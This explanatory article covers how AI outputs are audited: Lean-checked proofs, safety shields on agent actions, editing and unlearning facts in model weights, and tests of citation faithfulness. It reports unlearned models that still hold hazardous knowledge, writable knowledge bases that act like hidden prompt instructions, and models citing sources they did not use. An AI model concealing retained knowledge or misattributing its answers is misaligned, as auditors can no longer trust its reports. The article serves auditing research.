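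In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, provided a clear example by releasing a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

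The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

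Checking a proof this long takes a powerful computer, even if the checker is a small program. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An auditor without such a machine has to rely on people who have one, though many people can repeat the check.

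A Lean proof gives an auditor the axioms that the theorem depends on and every step from them to the conclusion. Few other kinds of answers come with such a complete record. The record shows why the theorem is true, but the model may have found the theorem in some other way.

### Where the method came from

The Navier–Stokes proof set off a dispute that no proof checker can settle. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related equations. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, Live Science reported in September 2026 ("Why would you ruin your career?").

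OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before its release, and says the proofs differ significantly. It wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science, OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

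Both teams used Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out. Lean's kernel would accept the same file whether the agents invented the method, found it in the literature or picked it up from someone's draft. Investigating where the method came from would require prompts, logs and records of training data. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. For the October results, according to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

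A certificate can show that an answer is right without showing where it came from. The origin doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it does matter for deciding who deserves credit. It also matters for whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies as a core question of trust.

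### Checking actions

People can check a theorem before they rely on it, but an agent that operates equipment or orders drugs may do harm before anyone reviews its actions. A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or corrects any that would break a formal rule. It needs no access to the agent's reasoning.

A simple shield checks only the next action, but some actions are harmless in themselves and leave the agent with no safe way out. A better shield therefore works out a set $W$ of states from which the agent can always stay safe. In state $s$ it allows an action $a$ only if every state that might follow is in that set:

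$$\text{allowed}(s,a) \iff \text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W.$$

A robot cart carrying medicines down a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second, for example, must not hit a closed door. It can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the shield checks once a second, the cart will travel 2 metres before the next check and may then need 2 more to brake. The shield therefore lets the cart keep its speed only if the door is at least 4 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

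Suppose the sensor reads 4 metres when the true distance is 3.5. The shield lets the cart continue, and a second later the cart has only 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the door at 1 metre per second. If the sensor is perfect but the floor is wet, the cart slows by only 0.8 metres per second every second. It then needs 2.5 metres to stop but has 2, so it hits the door at about 0.9 metres per second. In both cases the shield applied its rule correctly, but its model did not match the world.

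Marra and colleagues make the general point that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. Designers can allow for uncertainty, but then the guarantee may hold only with some probability, and looking further ahead can require much more computation. A rule can also be too cautious. A shield that never let the cart move would prevent it from hitting doors but would also make it useless. Shields can also operate during training, where they stop an agent from learning about dangerous actions by trying them.

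A shield on a program that orders drugs could block ibuprofen for any patient whose record lists warfarin, or send the order to a doctor first. Neither would help if the record omitted the warfarin, and the shield can't stop the patient from buying ibuprofen at a supermarket.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A checker compares a proof or an action with a formal statement, and the statement may not say what people meant. Buzzard gives a short example, which in ordinary notation is

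$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake should come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone tried to repair the statement by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be less than zero, no natural numbers would meet the condition. The statement would then be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

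This kind of mistake has happened with Navier–Stokes itself. In a March 2025 discussion among Lean users (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Kim Morrison criticised a formal version of the Millennium problem. It stated that a given "problem" has either a smooth solution or a breakdown, but the "problem" already included the initial conditions. For one fixed set of initial conditions, that statement is close to a truism. The real question is whether smooth solutions exist for every suitable set of initial conditions.

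The following January, somebody announced a result that relied on a formal statement from the same collection. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan wrote that the statement seemed wrong because it gave a solution's end time as a real number. Every real number is finite, but the Millennium problem asks about solutions that last forever. The collection's current page, Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, warns that its statements of two other problems are incomplete and not valid targets.

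More often, the formal theorem is correct but differs from the one the paper presents. According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may assume that the main theorem was checked.

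A subtler mismatch arose when OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns puzzles like the one about painkillers, with $n$ letters and at most three in each condition. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts, and the hypothesis says that no method can do fundamentally better. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the running time in OpenAI's paper with the slightly slower one in its Lean code:

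$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{O\left(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Both exponents grow more slowly than $n$, so either result refutes the hypothesis. But anyone who needs the faster time has to rely on the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object to translating whole proofs. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof, and that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever the paper contains. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper, because the kernel checked a different argument.

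### Ways to check a statement

People can read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Anthropic kept the statement file for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis short so that people could read it. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand, though he did not compare them with the papers. Reading works best when the definitions come from a library that experts have already vetted, as the definitions for the Riemann hypothesis did.

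It works less well in fields where the library has gaps. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that requires more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib contains. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

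A second team can also write its own formal version of the problem statement without copying the first. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* follows the notation of the official problem description and notes that document's errata, which show that the informal version can contain mistakes too. If someone then tries to prove in Lean that the two formal versions are equivalent, a mistake in only one of them should show up, but a misreading that both teams share would go undetected.

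Tests catch other errors, and trying zeros immediately exposes the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. Sometimes the proof also tests the statement. Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is correct, presumably because leaving a group off the list of finite simple groups would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. A proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad, though. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove.

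Tests and tools also need someone to decide what counts as cheating. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge in which a solver must fill in a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The organiser wants "true" or "false", but a solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. The kernel would accept this, so the tool's documentation requires a further check, by a person or another program, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

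These methods make a serious misstatement unlikely for a well-studied theorem whose statement many people have read. They offer less protection for a specification that one company writes for one product, which may have few readers and no established conventions for what it should contain.

### Questions with and without certificates

A question suits this kind of audit if people can define a right answer precisely and a program can check evidence for it in reasonable time. Many practical questions meet both conditions, such as whether a hospital rota gives every nurse enough rest or whether the arithmetic in a dose calculation is correct. A precise definition is not always enough. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows a proof short enough to check.

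Checking advice on warfarin fails earlier, at the premises. The truth of a theorem depends only on definitions and axioms, which the kernel is given. Whether ibuprofen makes people on warfarin bleed more depends on what happens in their bodies, and doctors learned about it by observing patients. If those observations were biased or recorded wrongly, checking a derivation will not reveal the error.

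A checker can still confirm that a quoted sentence in such an answer appears on the NHS page, that the advice follows from HL7's rule, and that the rule's conditions match the entries in the patient's record. Each check rules out one kind of error, but the auditor still has to judge the rule, the record and the page. For the 70-year-old, this includes deciding whether age alone is a reason for extra caution, which the experts behind the rule left unsettled.

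## Whether a stored fact can be found and changed

When an auditor finds that a system's advice is wrong, someone has to correct the system. In a knowledge graph, a pharmacist can delete one triple, add another and log both changes. A model's parametric memory has no entry to delete, and retraining a large model to fix one fact costs far too much. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find the weights behind a single fact and change only those.

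### How ROME rewrites a fact

Most of this work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods treat a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The outputs of the layer's neurons at one token form a list $k$, the key. A matrix $W$ turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If the token ends a person's name, the value can carry facts about that person.

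Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing. For example, a model completes the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves every activation, then runs it again with noise added to the embeddings of the name, which makes "French" much less likely. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, putting back one saved activation each time, and measures how much of the probability of "French" returns. The activations that restore the most probability tend to lie at the last token of the name, in a small group of intermediate layers.

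Suppose an engineer wants the model to say "English" instead. (Researchers often test with false facts, because the model is unlikely to have given the new answer before the edit.) ROME takes the key $k_*$ at "Darrieux" and searches for a value $v_*$ that would make "English" the likely next word. It then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

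The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one the layer produces now. The matrix $C$ is $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of ordinary text. Of all the matrices that turn $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$, the edited matrix changes the outputs for the sample keys least, measured by total squared distance, because $C^{-1}$ reduces the change along directions that ordinary keys often use. The change has rank one, so it moves the layer's output only along the direction of $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on the key.

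### Why other facts move

The new matrix acts on every key, not only on $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

In a two-dimensional example where $C$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, suppose the edited key is $k_* = (1, 0)$ and a related key is $k = (0.6, 0.8)$. The fraction is then 0.6, so the related key's output shifts by 0.6 of the edit. After an edit about ibuprofen and warfarin, that shift could be welcome if the related key belongs to naproxen and harmful if it belongs to paracetamol, but the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

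The engineer could instead require that the related key's output not change at all. In two dimensions, only one rank-one update meets both requirements, and it shifts the output for a third key, $(0, 1)$, by 0.75 times the edit in the opposite direction. ROME's original update did not change that key's output. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect many keys, but each independent key it protects leaves one fewer direction for the edit. AlphaEdit, one of ROME's successors, protects a large sample of keys in this way.

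Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They split a protected key into a part along the edited key and a part perpendicular to it. The more of the protected key lies along the edited key, the larger the weight change must be for the edit to succeed without changing the protected output.

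This is the same problem as in the three-feature network, except that keys overlap instead of features. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts side effects in real language models. Before any edit, they recorded each fact's activation at the last layer that tracing had identified. They measured the overlap between two facts as the cosine of the angle between their activations, which would be 0.6 for the pair of keys above. Then they edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed.

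Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between overlap and movement was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering. For an earlier method, which compares gradients, it was 0.31 to 0.69. Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of movements, which tends to raise a correlation, so randomly chosen pairs would probably give a lower one. A large movement also doesn't necessarily make a right answer wrong. An auditor can still use the measure to choose which of the 11,427 facts the researchers mapped to retest after an edit. These can include facts that seem unrelated to the edited one. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an edit to a political fact changes the model's answer about music.

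### Testing the edits

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing where a fact is stored gave no insight into which feed-forward layer would be best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers other than those tracing identified, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer. The edit may override what the rest of the network contributes, which would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model recalls a fact through many related neurons.

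A correct edit should also change whatever follows from the fact. When a player joins a new team, anything that depends on the team should change, while the player's nationality should not. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test both. Huang and colleagues used it to compare five editors on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

| Editor | Dependent facts correctly updated | Facts that should have stayed right but became wrong |
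|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, an edit reached 62.5% of the facts that depended on it and corrupted 64.7% of the nearby facts it should have left unchanged. AlphaEdit did worst on the second measure, although it was designed to preserve existing knowledge. Protecting a general sample of keys evidently did little to preserve the edited subject's other facts. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to work out what else should change, did best on both measures.

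Explicit facts can go stale in a similar way. If a database stores a player's team and league as separate triples, correcting the team leaves the league wrong, unless a rule derives the league from the team. An engineer can, however, see which arrangement the database uses.

Early tests also overstated how well editing methods worked because they used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while scoring each later one. A model that gets only the first of three tokens wrong can score two out of three, although it might not have recovered from that error when writing on its own. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced a test that lets the edited model write its own answer. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied both tests to Llama 3.1 8B after a long series of edits. AlphaEdit scored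 0.912 on the edited questions with teacher forcing and 0.604 without it. On questions that required the model to combine an edited fact with another step of reasoning, it scored 0.079.

The number of successive edits also matters, because a hospital would have to keep correcting its system for years. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. With both MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts, and AlphaEdit, the edits' success rate and the model's general language ability had fallen sharply after about 2,000 edits. When they instead gave the editor all 10,000 facts at once, the edits worked and the model remained usable.

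The cause lies in what each update takes into account. When MEMIT handles edits one at a time, it protects the sample keys but ignores earlier edits, and Liu and colleagues proved that the bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, which slows the growth to logarithmic. Their remedy is to keep two running totals. After $j$ edits with keys $k_i$ and intended changes $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$, measured from the original matrix $W_0$, the total change to the weights is

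$$\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^{\top} + \lambda_2KK^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^{\top}.$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the new facts relative to the old ones. Each edit adds one term to each sum, and the result is the same matrix that the editor would have produced from all the facts together, apart from rounding errors. An operator who kept each edit's terms could later subtract them to remove that edit from the sums. That would be useful for an audit, although the targets of later edits might still reflect the removed one.

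### Edits that ignore the word "not"

All these tests check whether the model gives the new answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, also tested prompts for which that answer would be wrong. After editing a model to give "English" as Darrieux's mother tongue, they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and it still answered "English". They then edited in the opposite statement, "is not English", and the model answered "English" to both versions of the prompt. All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated questions in all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether a sentence stating the new fact was true or false.

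ROME's design makes this less surprising. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" depends only on the words up to that point. It is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", so the edit inserts the same value in both cases. Later layers would have to combine that value with the "not", and the search for $v_*$ did not test whether they could.

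"Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" and "Is ibuprofen safe with food?" are identical through the word "ibuprofen", so an edit at that word to correct the first answer also enters the calculation of the second.

Language models tended to overlook "not" in fill-in prompts long before anyone edited them, so part of the failure on negation may come from the model rather than the edit. A fair test would compare the edited model with an unedited one completing a negated sentence about a fact it has learned well. The true-or-false result is harder to explain this way. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the editing method encourages shortcuts because it searches for the smallest change that produces a given word, much as an attacker searches for the smallest change to an image that will make a classifier mislabel it.

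### The repairs of 2026

Huang and colleagues address this by planning an edit's effects on related facts before changing the weights. Their editor lists the facts that should change along with the edit and those that should stay the same, then chooses the new values together, penalising edits whose keys lie close to a protected key. If the planned values would not make the model give the intended answers, the editor leaves the weights unchanged. This method improved both kinds of score on RippleEdits by at least 7%. The check before editing may matter more to an auditor than the higher scores, since the other methods generally carry out an edit whether or not it is likely to succeed.

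Jung, Son and Lim propose GLIME, a method that rehearses earlier edits while making new ones. It also trains the model on unrelated pairs of better and worse answers so that it keeps writing sensibly. When Llama wrote its own answers, GLIME scored 0.830 on the edited questions, against AlphaEdit's 0.604, and 0.800 on reworded questions, against 0.514.

These are large gains, but the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was still only 0.379, and the score for multi-step reasoning was 0.184. Neither repair has an objective that covers negated questions. The experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods would work on the much larger models most people use.

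Some researchers choose in advance where a fact will be stored, so they don't have to search for it. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes a system that turns a knowledge graph into a bank of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each entity in the graph gets its own adapter, and the operator adds the right one to the model when a question comes in. On a compact model that knew almost none of the facts beforehand, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 0.243 for relations with a single answer. Only the entity's own adapter had this effect. An engineer who wants to correct a fact about ibuprofen would therefore know which adapter to replace, but not which weights in it hold the fact.

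### Forgetting

Sometimes the aim is to remove knowledge rather than replace it, perhaps because the knowledge is dangerous or someone has a right to have it deleted. Unlearning methods train a finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers. This is difficult to audit because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it.

In the second part of their study of neurons, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous material. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 such models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before that training. A low score on an ordinary test was therefore poor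 evidence that the knowledge was gone. The other nine models may have lost it, or may still contain it in a form this test did not detect.

That uncertainty is hard to remove in a large model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect the knowledge in the weights directly instead of inferring it from the network's answers.

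As with the adapters, it helps to plan for removal during training. Anthropic describes a method that routes what a model learns about each of several risky subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, without hurting general performance. Restoring the knowledge through further training was also about as hard as when the data had been left out. But developers have to choose the subjects before training starts, so the method would not help a hospital that discovers a finished model has a single fact about ibuprofen wrong.

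### Changing the record instead

Deleting a triple from a database has none of these difficulties. But if a language model writes the final answer, it may still reproduce the deleted fact from its weights.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured how much of this recall survives. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions with about 50 triples from a knowledge graph in the prompt. Canedo replaced the triples with unrelated facts in one condition and included no facts in another. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones.

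| What the prompt contains | May also use its own knowledge | Must use only the supplied facts |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant triples | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Unrelated triples | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| No triples | 0.299 | 0.035 |

When the models could use their own knowledge, they still achieved about three-quarters of their no-graph score after the relevant triples were removed. Deleting those triples to stop the system from giving an answer would therefore often have failed.

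The instruction to use only the supplied facts nearly eliminated such answers. Canedo warns that the two instructions also produce answers in different formats, which affects the scoring, so the small difference in the top row means little. But format can't explain the fall to 0.005, because the same format scored 0.579 when the right triples were supplied.

This is encouraging for systems that look facts up, but the instruction, much like the weaker forms of unlearning, leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a prompt without the instruction can bring it out. A safer design would have an ordinary program check whether the search found a relevant triple and, if it did not, return "no record" without calling the model. The problem is smaller for private facts. Canedo's questions came from Wikidata, a public database that the models had almost certainly seen in training, whereas a model is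 unlikely to have memorized a hospital's own stock list.

More often the editor replaces a fact, so the record contradicts what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this by pairing each of 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already given their own answer and were then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

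An assistant that answers from memory and then checks a record is therefore less likely to accept a correction than one that reads the record first. The wording of the record seems to matter too. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies that seemed to contradict each other. In one, the researchers swapped a single name in a passage, and models kept their original answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passage was fluent and consistent throughout, and models followed it about 96% of the time. If an editor changes one word in a guideline but leaves the surrounding argument for the old advice, models may often keep their original answer, as in the first study.

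Well-known facts were harder to override. After the models had committed to an answer, each increase of about 2.7 times in a subject's monthly Wikipedia views (one log unit) cut the odds of following the record by 31 to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick followed the record 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the time for the most popular.

Studies disagree about whether models resist correction more on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change over time, or to be disputed, was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as the measure of change. That measure may be wrong for questions about films, since a film's director stays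 the same however often people edit its entry. Medical guidance does change, so the first result is probably the better guide for a hospital. If it holds there, models may resist correction most on the facts that need correcting most often.

Every sentence in Jeripity Venkata's experiment was false, so the 99.1% rate of following the record also shows how readily a mistaken or malicious entry takes effect. Canedo points out that anyone who can write to the knowledge base can influence the model's answers the way hidden instructions in a prompt can, but without any visible sign.

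*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which is meant to make a model answer from an outside record when that record conflicts with what the model has stored. LightEdit keeps corrections as text in a separate memory, and a small network selects those relevant to a question. If it finds one, LightEdit adds it to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. Otherwise, the unedited model answers as usual. On a standard set of questions, LightEdit scored 0.954 on the corrected facts and 0.997 on leaving other answers unchanged, compared with 0.914 and 0.379 for AlphaEdit.

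In the comparison, keeping corrections outside the weights worked much better. But the small network that chooses between corrections can be wrong, and if it misses the relevant one, the model gives its old answer as if it had never been corrected.

### What an auditor can certify

An engineer can log an edit to a model's weights as exactly as an edit to a database. ROME's edit consists of two vectors, and subtracting their outer product from the edited matrix $\hat W$ restores the original. But the log doesn't list the answers that changed. A program can compute that list for a rule engine from the deleted triple, while an auditor of a language model has to ask it questions before and after the edit and compare the answers.

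Suppose an auditor tests the edit on 3,000 questions drawn at random from those the hospital's staff put to the system, and it changes none of the answers it should have left alone. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the edit wrongly changed fewer than about 0.1% of answers to questions of that kind. That still allows up to about 1,000 wrongly changed answers per million questions. Testing the facts whose activations overlap most with the edited one is more likely to find damage, but those facts are not a random sample, so the results would not support the 0.1% estimate.

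| Change | What the auditor can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the weights | The exact change, and the answers to the questions tested | Rewordings, consequences, negations and untested facts |
| Unlearning | A lower score on a particular test | Whether the knowledge is still in the weights |
| Deleting a module planned in training | That the module is gone | Whether other parts of the model learned the same thing |
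| Edit to a triple, with a rule engine answering | Which conclusions changed | Whether the new triple is true |
| Edit to a triple, with a language model answering | Which record the model received | Whether the answer follows the record |

The last row describes most systems that combine a language model with a database. A hospital that removes a triple about ibuprofen from such a system can prove when it did so. To show that patients no longer receive the old advice, it has to test the model's answers after the removal and again whenever it changes the model or the instructions in the prompt.

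## Whether the cited source or the written steps produced the answer

A citation doesn't show that a model's advice came from the record it received, because the model may have recalled the advice and attached the citation to it. To test this, researchers alter the cited source or the written steps, then run the system again to see whether the answer changes.

### What the 57% figure means

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations test only for support, which some papers, such as *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), call faithfulness. A high "faithfulness" score therefore may not show that the document affected the statement.

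Some systems are designed to add citations through a second search after the answer is finished. A checking program can also attach a source after the text is written. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that found a citation did not support its sentence, located another passage that did, and moved the citation there without changing the sentence. The new citation was correct, but the checker chose the passage because it matched the sentence and had no information about whether the model had used it.

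It is less obvious what happens when a model writes its citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant material to the prompt should not change which document the model cites if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with sources. After the model answered a question, they appended a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it before.

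This is the source of the claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The model cited a document 57% of the time after someone had altered it, which does not mean that 57% of citations in ordinary use point to documents the model ignored. The rate also excludes the 30 to 37% of reruns in which the phrase did not reappear in the answer. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered document while still citing the original.

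### Planting four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their main test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers take four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most letters, and append them to a passage that the answer did not cite.
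3. The model answers again from the altered passages, with the same instructions. It always picks the most likely token, so the answer can't change by chance.
4. A program finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.
5. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage for that sentence when they have planted nothing.

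In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on Ledger that contains this fact. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that never mentions Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

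In this version of the test, the rate to subtract is zero, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that passage for that sentence. The control matters more when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a *different* sentence. The model then cites the altered passage somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control. It cites the same passage 100% of the time when the words are not planted, because the researchers selected passages that it had already cited.

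The main test gave these results:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%, and different counting methods explain only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun. In their control runs, the four words came back in 60 to 74% of answers, so counting only those answers would raise 14% to about 23% at most. Command R+ may also be more prone to this behaviour, because Cohere's procedure has it write the answer without citations first and then a second version with them.

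Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than the test can support. When the model cited the passage about Ledger in its original answer, it may well have taken the answer from that passage. The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, so the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, but it doesn't show that the original citation was false. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may just be following instructions, since the altered passage does contain words from the answer and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages.

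Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether better training would help. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. They tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one, R-Search, did worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 percentage points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points. Since that is half the original rate on Natural Questions, training that prevented a quarter of the moved citations could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searches to give every model the same passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves. Still, the result makes sense, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the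 passage it used.

### Changing the fact instead

Planting words shows what attracts a citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer came from by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. A model that gives the false date must have taken it from the passages, while one that still gives the original date probably relied on memory.

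Given passages altered to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them. The citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd. When the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed from 1977 to 1952 in the passages, the same model still answered 1977 and cited three passages that no longer gave that date.

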